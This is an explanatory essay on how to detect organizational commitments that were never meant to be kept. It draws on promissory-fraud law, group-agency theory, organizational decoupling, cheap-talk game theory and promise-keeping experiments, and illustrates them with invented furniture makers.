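# Detecting commitments an organization never intended to keep

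## What makes a commitment insincere rather than merely broken?

An organization's commitment is insincere if the organization never intended to keep it. Many public commitments lapse, such as a company's promise to cut its emissions by some date, a government's promise not to raise taxes, or an AI developer's promise not to release a model before testing it. Some of these organizations meant what they said and later gave up, so an insincere commitment can look from outside exactly like an honest one that failed.

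Suppose two furniture makers, Hallam and Pryce, announce in 2020, in almost the same words, that by 2027 they will buy timber only from certified forests. In 2024 both drop the pledge and blame the price of certified wood. Hallam had hired a specialist buyer, signed contracts with certified mills and moved 40 percent of its supply before prices doubled. Pryce's directors had agreed, a week before the announcement, that nobody would spend anything on the pledge. They wanted a contract with a retailer that asked its suppliers for one. Both companies broke a promise, but Pryce also lied, because its directors didn't intend to keep the pledge when they made it. (This treats the directors' intentions as Pryce's, and leaves aside whether a company can have intentions at all and whose they would be.) A customer who had only the press releases and retractions could not tell which company had lied.

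Breaking a promise and lying are different wrongs that people easily confuse. In *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, the law professors Ayres and Klass (2004) explain that a promise obligates the speaker and, in most settings, also tells the listener that the speaker intends to keep it. Only the statement of intention can be true or false, and it concerns what the speaker intends at the time of the promise. Ayres and Klass quote the English judge Lord Bowen, who wrote in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

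Sincerity depends on what the promiser intended when making the promise. *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006) concludes that what a promise conveys about intention is true or false at that moment, and that later performance cannot change this. A promise can therefore be sincere and kept, sincere and broken, insincere and kept, or insincere and broken.

| | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
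| **Sincere** | Hallam reaches 100 percent certified timber by 2027 | Hallam tries, prices double, Hallam gives up (an abandoned commitment) |
| **Insincere** | Pryce's mills switch to certified wood for their own reasons, and Pryce meets the target without trying | Pryce drops a pledge it never planned to act on |

An insincere promise that comes true is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it, but ordinary speakers still seem to count it as a lie. In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) gave American volunteers a story in which Coco promises his wife not to drink at a party. Coco intends to drink but is almost certain he won't be able to, because he believes the hosts never serve alcohol. About 90 percent of 44 readers said that Coco had lied, although the story suggested he would come home sober. When a new group could also call the promise "deceptive", a milder word, 24 out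 of 26 still called it a lie. These results come from small samples and a single story, but they fit the definition well, because people judged Coco by his state of mind even though he was likely to keep the promise. An organization that pledges to do what was going to happen anyway may similarly build a record of kept promises without having meant any of them.

### Cases between the poles

Pryce's directors intended not to act. A promiser can also lack the intention to act without intending not to act, and Ayres and Klass illustrate the difference with an example. Leona signs an option contract with Donald that requires her, within a year, either to buy his land for $100,000 or to pay him $5,000. Nobody would take this to mean that she will buy. But suppose Leona is building a shopping mall next door, has already decided against buying, and only wants to keep the land away from a competitor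 for a year. Donald set a low price for the option because he thought he had a fair chance of a sale. He has lost money because he had a false impression of Leona's plans, even though she has fully complied with the contract.

Not intending to do something is therefore weaker than intending not to do it. It also covers promisers who have not decided, who mean either to perform or to pay compensation, or who have never thought about the matter. An option contract allows for all of these, but an ordinary pledge does not, because its audience takes it to express a positive intention to perform. If a press office drafts a pledge and nobody with any authority considers whether to carry it out, the pledge is insincere by the definition above, though most people would judge it less harshly than what Pryce did.

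Conditional intentions are harder to classify. All intentions depend on conditions, and someone who says "I intend to go to the meeting" does not mean to turn up if it is cancelled. If every unspoken condition made a promise insincere, all promises would be insincere. In *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, Klass (2009) tries to draw the line using the example of Jones, a coffee-shop owner who contracts to buy the building next door. Jones has credit problems and intends to complete the purchase only if she gets a construction loan. If the loan falls through and she walks away, she is following her original plan. If she walks away because a Starbucks opens across the street, she has changed her mind, even though she would have said from the start, if asked, that a Starbucks would make her reconsider.

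Klass distinguishes the two conditions by how Jones plans. Jones takes it for granted that no Starbucks will open, so its absence is a "background" condition. She treats the loan as an open question, so it is a "foreground" condition, and the other side would want to know about a foreground condition on a promise. Klass explains why with arithmetic. Let *P* be the chance that a promiser with no hidden condition carries out the promise, and let *a* be the chance that the hidden condition will hold. The audience believes the chance of performance is *P*, but it is actually *a* × *P*. If *P* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.5, the audience believes the chance is 90 percent when it is 45 percent.

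Even that understates the problem, because the condition changes what the promiser does in the meantime. Klass's example is a Hawaiian mall whose owners signed a ten-year lease with a food business in January 1972. The tenants arranged financing, ordered equipment and hired chefs. The owners kept offering the space to others, and in June 1973 they told the tenants it was no longer available. On Klass's reading, the owners had meant to honor the lease only if they didn't find a better tenant, and they lowered *a* themselves by looking for one. In other cases the condition lowers *P*, since a promiser who may never have to perform has less reason to prepare.

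An undisclosed condition makes a promise insincere when the promiser sees a real chance that it will release them from the promise and the audience would not have assumed it. Courts have sometimes treated such conditions as fraud. What an audience assumes is a matter of degree. Ayres and Klass think it is more acceptable to hold back a condition about something unwelcome, such as a rise in production costs, than one about something the promiser hopes for, such as a better offer. Hallam's unspoken "unless prices double" looks harmless by that standard. A company that privately means to keep its pledge only while its competitors keep theirs is much harder to excuse, at least if it had reason to doubt that they would.

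Other people intend to keep a promise but have no good reason to think they will succeed. Marsili's volunteers also read about a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and intends to try, but is almost certain that the damage is too serious. Of 41 readers, 73 percent called this a lie, clearly fewer than for the party story. Marsili concludes that a promise is insincere if the promiser either doesn't intend to keep it or doesn't believe they will. The definition used here is narrower and depends only on intention. By that definition the mechanic is sincere, though still at fault for misleading the customer about the odds.

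Ayres and Klass argue that a promise conveys both an intention to do something and a probability of doing it, which the listener may take to be at least 50 percent unless the context suggests otherwise. It often does. For example, an opium smoker's declared intention to quit conveys a lower probability than a roommate's declared intention to do the dishes. A promiser can misstate the probability knowingly, as the mechanic does, or recklessly, by never checking it. If Hallam had announced its target without finding out whether the world's certified forests could supply enough wood, its pledge would have been sincere but reckless.

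Calling every promise that is unlikely to be kept reckless would be too strict. People promise to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking, though many others have failed at these things, and *The Promising Puzzle* points out that these are among the most important promises anyone makes. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić, 2013) defends them on the ground that when an outcome is up to us, our reasons for bringing it about can make it rational to believe that we will, even if the evidence points the other way. This defense fits the smoker better than the mechanic, whose success depends on the state of the car. Good intentions also cannot excuse every promise. Marsili grants that nobody can rationally intend to do what they are certain they will not do, so a company that knows its target is impossible cannot say that it meant to try.

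The last of the intermediate cases is the most uncomfortable, because there may be nothing wrong with the promiser. Sometimes a promise is worth making today but, for reasons anyone could foresee, will not be worth keeping tomorrow. Economists call this time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. One of its examples is a flood plain. A government would like people to build their houses elsewhere, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. To use invented numbers, building elsewhere would cost the homeowners an extra $10 million in total. If they build on the plain, levees would cost the government $50 million, and without levees floods would do $80 million of damage. The best outcome is that everyone believes the announcement and builds elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, a government that cares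 about its citizens will spend $50 million to prevent $80 million of damage. The homeowners can foresee this, so they build on the plain, and the country spends $50 million on levees when it could have spent $10 million on building elsewhere.

Nobody in this story is shortsighted, and the government's goals never change. But its situation does, because by the time it has to act on the announcement, the announcement has already influenced the public or failed to. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* retells the flood example and says the public may come to discount such announcements as cheap talk.

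Whether the announcement is insincere depends on how far ahead the minister has looked. A minister who firmly means to refuse the levees, but has not thought about what refusing will be like with a thousand houses under threat, is sincere and will probably break the promise. A minister who has thought about it and knows the levees will be built does not intend to refuse, though both ministers would give the same speech. Ayres and Klass ask whether George H. W. Bush already knew, when he made his campaign pledge "read my lips: no new taxes", that the budget might well require new taxes, or whether an unexpected downturn changed his mind. They leave the question open, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it from the line alone.

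### Why the difference matters

People decide how much to stake on a promise partly by what they think the promiser intends. If they were wrong about that from the first day, every decision they made afterward rested on false information, and learning the truth earlier would have saved them the expense. The tenants in Hawaii bought equipment for a kitchen they would never use. An honest change of heart would have left them with the same equipment, but there would have been no hidden intention for them to discover at the start. Some legal scholars have argued that the law should ask how likely performance was and leave intention out of it. Klass replies that likelihood depends in large part on intention, because someone who means to perform prepares for it and turns down plans that would get in the way.

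The distinction also matters to people deciding whether to believe the next promise. Hallam's failure is evidence about the timber market more than about Hallam, so a new pledge from Hallam deserves consideration if prices fall. Pryce's failure is a reason to doubt whatever Pryce promises next, on timber or anything else. An audience that only counts broken promises will trust Hallam too little and Pryce too much, and the count will even favor Pryce if its mills happen to switch to certified wood.

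Rule-makers need a different remedy for each kind of failure. A penalty for every broken promise would punish Hallam as heavily as Pryce, and Hallam would sensibly respond by promising less. A penalty for insincerity would spare Hallam, but someone would have to prove what Pryce's directors intended. Hidden conditions call for disclosure. Ayres and Klass favor treating every promise as a statement of intent to perform unless the promiser says otherwise, partly because this gives promisers with reservations a reason to admit them. None of these remedies helps with the flood plain, where even an honest minister will give way. The remedy there is to remove the minister's freedom to do so, for instance with a law against building on the plain. But officials' freedom to change course is sometimes worth protecting. Ayres and Klass would exempt even insincere campaign promises from liability, because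 they want officials to decide on the merits when the time comes.

All of this assumes that someone can find out what the promiser intended, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence comes from the wording of the commitment, what the organization did to follow through, the pattern of abandonment (when and under what circumstances it gave up, and who else did so at the same time), and internal records such as minutes and emails. Hallam and Pryce match in their wording and, at least from a distance, in how they quit, but they differ in a few years of purchasing contracts and in the minutes of one board meeting.

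## Whose intention counts when an organization makes a promise?

Pryce's directors agreed together to do nothing, so there is little doubt about what Pryce intended. Most organizations' intentions are harder to determine. One example is Dunmore, a third furniture maker that also pledged in 2020 to buy only certified timber by 2027. Its chief executive read the pledge aloud at a trade fair and meant it. The communications staff had written it, using Hallam's press release as a model, and never asked whether the company could afford it. Certified timber would have cost Dunmore an extra $3 million a year. Only the board could approve spending on that scale, but it never discussed the expense, and the finance department budgeted for ordinary timber in all five years of its plan. Dunmore dropped the pledge in 2024.

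Nobody at Dunmore lied. The chief executive believed what she said, the writers thought the money was someone else's responsibility, and the finance staff had promised nothing. But a retailer who took the pledge as a sign that Dunmore would change its buying was wrong from the first day. Real companies get into this position too. In 2019 the heads of many large American companies signed the Business Roundtable's statement that they would serve all their stakeholders, most of them apparently without asking their boards.

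### Can a company intend anything?

One answer is that only individuals have intentions, and that "Dunmore intends" is shorthand for what some person at Dunmore intends. The obvious person is the one who spoke, and she was sincere, so on this view the pledge was sincere. But then a company could easily deceive people, without its pledge counting as insincere, by sending out a spokesperson who knew nothing.

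The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List hold that some groups have attitudes of their own, which come from the group's way of making decisions and can differ from the attitudes of every member. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines that the employee-owners of a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them, A, B and C, judge as follows.

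| | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the danger serious?** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Does the protection work?** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Is the loss of pay bearable?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Should we make the sacrifice?** | No | No | No | No |

If the owners vote on the sacrifice itself, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on each of the three reasons and the decision follows logically from the results, the company makes a sacrifice that all of its owners oppose. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group cannot be sure of both following its members' opinions on every question and keeping its own opinions consistent. Pettit considers groups that choose consistency to be agents in their own right.

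Suppose this company votes on each reason separately, sets the money aside and promises its insurer that it will install the equipment. A, B and C each think the purchase is a mistake, yet it would be strange to call the promise insincere, because the company has decided to keep it and has made arrangements to do so. At Dunmore, by contrast, the chief executive supported the pledge, but the company had made no arrangements to keep it.

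Sceptics about group minds point out that members can foresee the results of such votes. Any one of the three owners can block the sacrifice by misreporting a single opinion. If A denies that the danger is serious, the majority on that question flips and the company doesn't make the purchase. The company's apparent judgment may then be the result of one member's tactics. This is a fair reason to doubt that companies literally have minds, and few of them decide by voting on premises anyway. But it doesn't show that the speaker's sincerity settles whether the company intends to keep a promise. Whether or not companies have minds, they keep their promises through the procedures by which they commit money and people, so we should look for their intentions in those procedures.

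### One guilty mind or several partial ones

Courts face the same problem whenever they must decide what a company knew. In American securities law, a false statement to investors is fraud only if the defendant acted with "scienter", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A court can require that at least one responsible person had this state of mind, or it can combine what different employees knew, so that a company may count as knowing something that no one person in it knew. In its strict sense, "collective scienter" refers to the second approach.

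Lawyers often cite a case about Tellabs, a maker of equipment for fiber-optic networks. From December 2000 its executives told investors that a new switching system was "available now" and that its predecessor was "still going strong". Shareholders sued, alleging that Tellabs shipped none of the new systems in the months that followed. They also alleged that it was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of the old ones that they had not asked for, and had to lease extra storage space for the returns. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), the appeals judge Richard Posner had to decide whether these allegations supported a strong inference that the company itself had meant to deceive.

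Quoting an earlier case, Posner looked to the individual officials who made or approved a company's statement, or who supplied information for it, rather than adding together what different employees knew. He wrote that a clerk might overstate the earnings by accident and executives might repeat the figure in good faith. Automatically charging the company with the clerk's mistake would give it "a state of mind that none of its employees had". But he did not require the shareholders to name the officials responsible. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, anyone could infer that some official who approved the announcement knew better. SEC Actions' *Tellabs on Remand* reported that the same inference held for Tellabs because the two systems were so important to the company, and that the complaint met the required standard. The D&O Diary's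 *Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux* (2008) described this reasoning as a broad concept of "collective scienter", but the court still required a guilty mind in at least one official.

Tellabs concerned a statement about present sales, and promises are a little different. The General Motors inference works when a statement is so large that somebody senior must have checked it. If an airline pledged to stop burning kerosene within five years, somebody senior would surely know whether it had a plan. But a furniture maker's board can miss a pledge about timber, as Dunmore's did.

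Combining what individual members had in mind also works better for establishing an organization's knowledge than its intention. The chief executive knew about the pledge and the finance staff knew about the budget, so together they knew that the pledge had no funding. But if none of them ever thought about whether to keep the pledge, combining their states of mind can't produce a decision to break it. It can show that nobody with the power to keep the pledge intended to, which is enough to make the promise insincere, even where it falls well short of fraud.

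### How organizations promise without meaning it

Sociologists have argued for decades that organizations benefit from muddles like Dunmore's, even if this one looks like an accident. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). People firmly expect a respectable organization to have certain policies and departments. Organizations that adopt them gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the policies and departments help with the work. To keep the legitimacy without disrupting the work, organizations use decoupling, which means they let their daily activity diverge from their formal structure and don't coordinate the two too closely.

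Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, studied Swedish municipalities. In one town, voters wanted many new buildings, but the town could afford only one large project. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and told voters they would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. During the following year, the town built a new town hall. Brunsson calls this organizational hypocrisy. An organization facing demands it cannot reconcile can satisfy some people with talk, others with formal decisions and others with what it produces.

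Brunsson adds that no individual has to be inconsistent for this to happen, because different groups in the organization can do the talking, deciding and producing. Budgets illustrate this better than the school does, since the same politicians wrote both of the school's lists and may well have known what they were doing. In a budget, some officials argue for spending and others try to limit it. They reach a compromise, and much of it is never carried out, even though everyone may have argued honestly.

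Brunsson also noticed that what happens to a decision depends on who starts it. When politicians decide something and hand it to administrators, there is plenty of room for debate, but the decision often isn't carried out because administrators who dislike it can resist it effectively. When administrators propose something they already want to do and the politicians approve it, it usually gets done. Brunsson expects organizations to prefer the top-down route when they don't want action. It therefore helps to find out whether a pledge started with the people who would have to carry it out or, like Dunmore's, in the press office.

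### When pretending turns into practice

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study how companies communicate about social responsibility, argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between words and deeds can help an organization improve. Aspirational talk describes an organization in terms its current practice does not yet match. Once a company has called itself sustainable, its employees may start to expect it to be, and its critics can quote the claim back to it. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), they set aside the speaker's sincerity because it is hard to establish and, they say, irrelevant to whether the talk succeeds.

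Their best evidence comes from case studies. One found that Shell's language about sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually changed some of what it did. But their *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020) gives a counterexample. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all declared their support for ending child slavery, while child labor continued to supply cheap cocoa from West Africa. The authors conclude that aspirations work only if audiences take them seriously and demand action. They also warn of "aspirational inflation", in which people hear so many grand aims that they stop expecting anything from new ones.

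Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn tried to specify more exactly when adoption for show becomes real. Meyer and Rowan had assumed that outsiders take a formal policy on trust. *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (2021) examines what happens if outsiders cannot see behind the policy at first (the "bait") but later can (the "switch"). An earlier short version by Haack and Schoeneborn, *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, sets out the mathematics. Each firm in an industry has either not adopted a practice, adopted it for show, or adopted it for real. In each period, its probability of moving from one state to another depends on whether outsiders can see what firms are doing.

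Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose 100 firms have adopted nothing. If outsiders can see everything, no firm pretends, and 2 percent of the non-adopters adopt for real each year. After ten years, about 18 firms have done so. Now suppose outsiders see nothing for the first five years, and half of the remaining non-adopters adopt for show each year. By the end of year five, about 97 firms are pretending. Outsiders can then see everything, and each year the scrutiny embarrasses 10 percent of the pretenders into doing what they said. After ten years, about 40 firms have adopted for real, more than twice as many as in the first case.

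The result depends heavily on what the pretenders do once people can see them. If 60 percent of them dropped the practice each year instead of brazening it out, the total would be about 20, hardly better than openness from the start. The model therefore needs several things to be true:

- Going straight from nothing to real adoption is difficult, so that little is lost by letting firms pretend for a while.
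- Dropping the practice is difficult too, especially for firms that have adopted it for real and have the public watching them.
- The pretenders are hypocrites, apparently in something like Brunsson's sense of answering conflicting demands, and not plain opportunists.
- Scrutiny actually arrives. The University of Lausanne (2016), in a summary of the research, suggests that firms which really comply will push for it, because they want customers to be able to tell them from the rest.

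That last condition looks the shakiest, since firms with something to hide will presumably push back. Haack and Schoeneborn say that their probabilities need more empirical support. Even where the mechanism works, it doesn't make the original promise sincere. A firm that pledged for show in 2020 and complied in 2027 made an insincere promise that came true, and anyone who relied on it in 2021 was relying on a promise the firm didn't yet intend to keep. The model gives a reason to be patient with some insincere promises, but not to overlook their insincerity.

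### When the promisers have left

Long pledges often outlast the people who made them. Suppose Hallam's chief executive retires in 2023, and her successor tells customers that the timber pledge was hers and not his. He has a point if only individuals can promise, but his excuse is much weaker on Pettit's account. Any group that makes decisions over many years will eventually face a question that its earlier decisions have already answered. Its present members can let the earlier view stand, or they can decide afresh and risk contradicting it. Either way, the earlier view belongs to the group. The customers also gave their contracts to Hallam rather than to its chief executive, and Hallam still holds those contracts.

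A promise that was sincere when made does not become insincere because a successor changes the plan. If Hallam made plans in 2020 to meet its pledge and new managers later dropped it, the commitment counts as abandoned. The case is different if the promiser expected the change. A chief executive close to retirement who announces a target for 2050 knows that other people will decide whether to meet it. If she means to act only while she is in charge, and does nothing to commit or persuade her successors, the company's intention depends on her staying. An audience that hears a promise from the company is unlikely to assume that condition.

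When new managers repeat a pledge in an annual report, they are telling people what the company intends now, so their own plans determine whether the repeated pledge is sincere. A pledge can therefore be sincere in 2020 and insincere when a different board reprints it in 2023. Conversely, if a new board at Dunmore had found the $3 million and then reaffirmed the pledge, the reaffirmation would have been sincere although the original was not.

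### A working test

The practical question is therefore whether the people able to authorize performance planned for it when the organization made the promise. Hallam passes this test, and so does Pettit's company, whose owners disliked the purchase but set the money aside. Pryce fails because its directors decided against acting, and Dunmore fails because its board never considered the matter. A promise that fails the test is insincere, but that doesn't mean anyone lied, so who deserves blame, and how much, is a separate question.

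The plan can be simple. If Dunmore's chief executive had been able to approve the spending alone, and had meant to start work on it the next week, that would have been enough. The plan can also be a bad one, since a company can sincerely intend something and go about it badly. But the company has to mean to follow it. A board that approves a detailed timetable on the understanding that nobody will follow it is decoupling again.

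Promises to refrain from something are the hardest to test this way, because keeping them may need no budget or staff. A company that promises never to sell its customers' data can keep its word by doing nothing. Planning to keep such a promise means deciding in advance who has the power to refuse a buyer's tempting offer, and working out whether the company could manage without the money.

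## Why would anyone believe a promise that costs nothing to make?

Suppose a retailer asks 100 furniture makers to pledge that by 2027 they will buy only certified timber. Seventy, like Hallam, would mean it, and 30, like Pryce, would not. The retailer knows these proportions but not which makers are sincere. Being believed would bring any maker $10 million in profit from new orders, and making the pledge costs nothing.

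If only the sincere makers pledged, the retailer could trust every pledge. But then each of the other 30 could gain 10 by putting out a press release, and nothing would hold it back. So all 100 pledge. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a maker who has pledged is sincere, with each 1 standing for the certainty that a maker of that kind will pledge:

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

Sincere and insincere makers send the same message, which game theorists call pooling. If they sent different messages, they would be separating. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an insincere maker pledges divided by the probability that a sincere one does, is therefore 1, and the retailer believes the same thing as before anyone pledged.

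Who suffers depends on how sure the retailer needs to be that a supplier will keep its pledge. If 60 percent is enough, it orders from everyone, and 30 of its suppliers break their pledges. If it needs 80 percent, it orders from nobody, and 70 honest makers lose business they deserved. Hallam cannot fix this by rewording its pledge, because Pryce can copy any sentence Hallam writes. If Hallam makes no pledge, the retailer will probably take its silence as an admission. Every company in an industry may therefore make a pledge that no customer finds informative.

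### When free talk works

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. They argue that such messages can still have value, contrary to the common view, because listeners act on what they hear and a speaker may be worse off if the listener gets things wrong.

Their example is Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one easy job. If a talented Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less talented Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can take her word for it. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be talented even if she isn't. The furniture makers are in this second position.

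Statements that cost nothing to make do sometimes reveal differences between people in real markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. A patient seller could use a round number too, but doesn't want the lower offers. Pryce, by contrast, wants everything that Hallam's pledge brings, and so has reason to make the same pledge.

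Many cases lie between these, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of them in 1982. In their model, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Suppose each maker plans to certify some share of its timber, with every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and would like to pass for a maker planning 10 points more. The retailer can't believe exact figures, because makers would inflate them, and would inflate them further if the retailer started subtracting. But it can believe a choice between "a little" and "a lot", if it takes the first to mean 0 to 30 percent (15 on average) and the second to mean 30 to 100 percent (65 on average). A maker planning 20 percent would like to pass for 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it admits to "a little". If makers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the retailer couldn't believe even this rough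 message. In the example of the 100 makers, the insincere ones want to pass for completely sincere, so allowing vaguer wording won't get them to answer truthfully.

### Two tests for a promise

Sally cannot change her ability by talking about it. A promise is different, because it concerns something the speaker has yet to do, and being believed may change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to it:

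- A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out.
- A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

A woman who wants company at dinner and tells a friend which restaurant she is going to passes both tests. If he believes her, she has good reason to go there, and she would gain nothing by sending him somewhere else. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails both tests if each partner would rather slack off whatever the other does. Being believed gives the speaker no reason to keep the promise, and the speaker wants the partner to work hard whether or not the speaker plans to.

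In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a promise that passes the first test and fails the second. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone, and catches more if the other hunts stag. Each cell gives Artemis's payoff and then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
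|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe the promise, because she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope competes for rabbits. Since Artemis would make the same promise whatever she planned, Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

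Calliope also has a lot to lose. If *p* is the chance that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits. Stag is better only if *p* is above 87.5 percent. If she trusted Artemis as much as the retailer trusts a pledge, at 70 percent, she would expect 6.3 from stag and 7.7 from rabbits, so she would hunt rabbits.

Farrell had already answered this objection in 1988. His reply, quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), is that the objection's force depends on whether the speaker chooses her move before or after her message. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits when she speaks, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If she speaks first and then decides, the matter is less clear, because she does best by hunting stag if she expects Calliope to believe her.

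Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, who played Aumann's game and two less risky variants for small sums. Without messages, pairs reached the best outcome 16 percent of the time. When one player could send a message before choosing, pairs reached it 86 percent of the time, and senders who promised the risky move made that move 94 percent of the time. When the sender chose before writing the message, and everyone knew this, pairs reached the best outcome 38 percent of the time, and 57 percent of the promises were true. Behavior varied widely between groups in this version, and on the most cautious statistical test the results did not differ from those without messages. In a further game, where breaking the promise always paid better, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate and about a tenth of those did.

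People believe promises that fail the second test, and they are often right to if the speaker is still undecided and would gain by following through. This doesn't apply to Pryce, whose directors had decided a week before the announcement not to follow through. They were in the same position as Artemis would be if she had already packed her rabbit snares.

### What lying costs the liar

A pledge could tell the retailer something if some makers disliked lying. Suppose half of the 30 insincere makers dislike it too much to make a false pledge for a gain of 10. Then 85 makers pledge, of whom 70 are sincere, and the retailer's confidence in a pledge rises from 70 to 82 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 1 to 0.5.

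*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models lies that cost more the further they stray from the truth. The cost may come from the risk of a penalty, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Almost everyone still exaggerates, because listeners expect exaggeration and mark every claim down, so someone who told the truth would look worse than they are. A maker planning to certify 40 percent of its timber might announce 55, and the retailer would correctly read this as 40. But nobody can promise more than 100 percent, so makers planning 80 and makers planning 100 end up making the same promise. Kartik finds some of this pooling at the top however strong the dislike of lying, although it shrinks as the cost rises. A pledge to buy only certified timber is a promise of 100 percent, so the retailer should expect to learn least from it.

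There is good evidence that many people dislike lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 studies in which more than 44,000 participants privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and earned more by reporting a higher number. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payments 500-fold made little difference, though even the largest were small compared with the value of a supply contract. In new experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when the experimenters could see the true result. They concluded that people want to be honest and also want to be seen as honest.

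*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested promises in a game between two strangers. Player A can stay out, and both get $5, or can trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. If A gets nothing, A never learns whether B refused to roll or the roll failed. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. If both players were selfish, A would ignore the message and B would never roll.

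The share of B players who chose to roll rose from 44 percent without messages to 67 percent with them. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid $7. Across both versions, 79 percent of those who promised to roll did so, against 33 percent of those who made no promise. Trusting was worth $10 to A if B rolled, so on average it paid about $7.90 after a promise and $3.30 without one. Promises were also much more common among the B players who rolled (73 percent) than among those who did not (26 percent), whereas in the retailer's case those two figures would be equal.

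Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by B's guilt about letting A down, which is stronger the more B thinks A was counting on the roll. Let *t* be the probability B thinks A assigns to a roll, and let *s* be B's sensitivity to guilt. Refusing to roll is then worth 14 − 10*st* to B, and rolling is worth 10. With *s* at 0.5 and *t* at 0.6, refusing is worth 11, so B refuses. If a promise raises *t* to 0.9, refusing is worth only 9.5, so B rolls and the promise is self-committing.

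That is probably not the whole explanation. B's average estimate of what A expected was 63 percent among those who promised and 55 percent among the rest, a difference that looks too small to explain such a large gap in behavior. The people who promise may simply be more trustworthy. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports a similar experiment in which players could send messages but not promises, and their average trustworthiness did not fall. This would be good news for the retailer, which wants to know which makers will perform, whether the promise made them trustworthy or only revealed that they were.

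People also seem to keep their promises after a short delay. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider had more than 700 students in Zurich and at Yale play the same kind of game, and some of the B players decided three weeks after sending their message. Communication raised cooperation by about half, and the delay did not weaken the effect, though corporate pledges usually run for years.

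A more serious doubt is whether any of this applies to organizations. In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) ran the trust game with individuals and with teams of two who discussed their decisions in a private chat. Teams made clear promises to roll about as often as individuals did (56 percent against 57), but they kept only 27 percent of those promises, while individuals kept 60 percent. The other side still believed the teams, even though trusting a team that had promised returned $2.70 on average and staying out would have paid $5.

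The chats show that almost half the teams had decided what to do before they wrote their first message, which is the order of events that made Aumann's criticism compelling. Among the teams that decided in advance not to roll, 36 percent went on to promise that they would. These promises were insincere in the strictest sense. One player asked whether refusing made them a bad person, and the partner replied "yeah but me too so whatever", adding that it was "worth the guilt".

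Nielsen and colleagues think that teammates support each other in acting selfishly. To test this, they ran sessions in which one person decided for both members of the team and the partner shared the payoff but could not speak. These deciders kept their promises more often than individuals playing for themselves, so the broken promises seem to come from the conversation rather than from loyalty to a colleague's income. Two students playing for a few dollars are very different from a board of directors, but boards also talk before they decide. A retailer that relies on people's ordinary discomfort with lying should probably expect less of that discomfort from a company than from a person.

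### The value of the next contract

Another team reasoned that it would not meet the other side again and that "they wont know what we pick". Most companies do expect to meet their customers again, which can make a promise believable even if nobody involved feels guilt.

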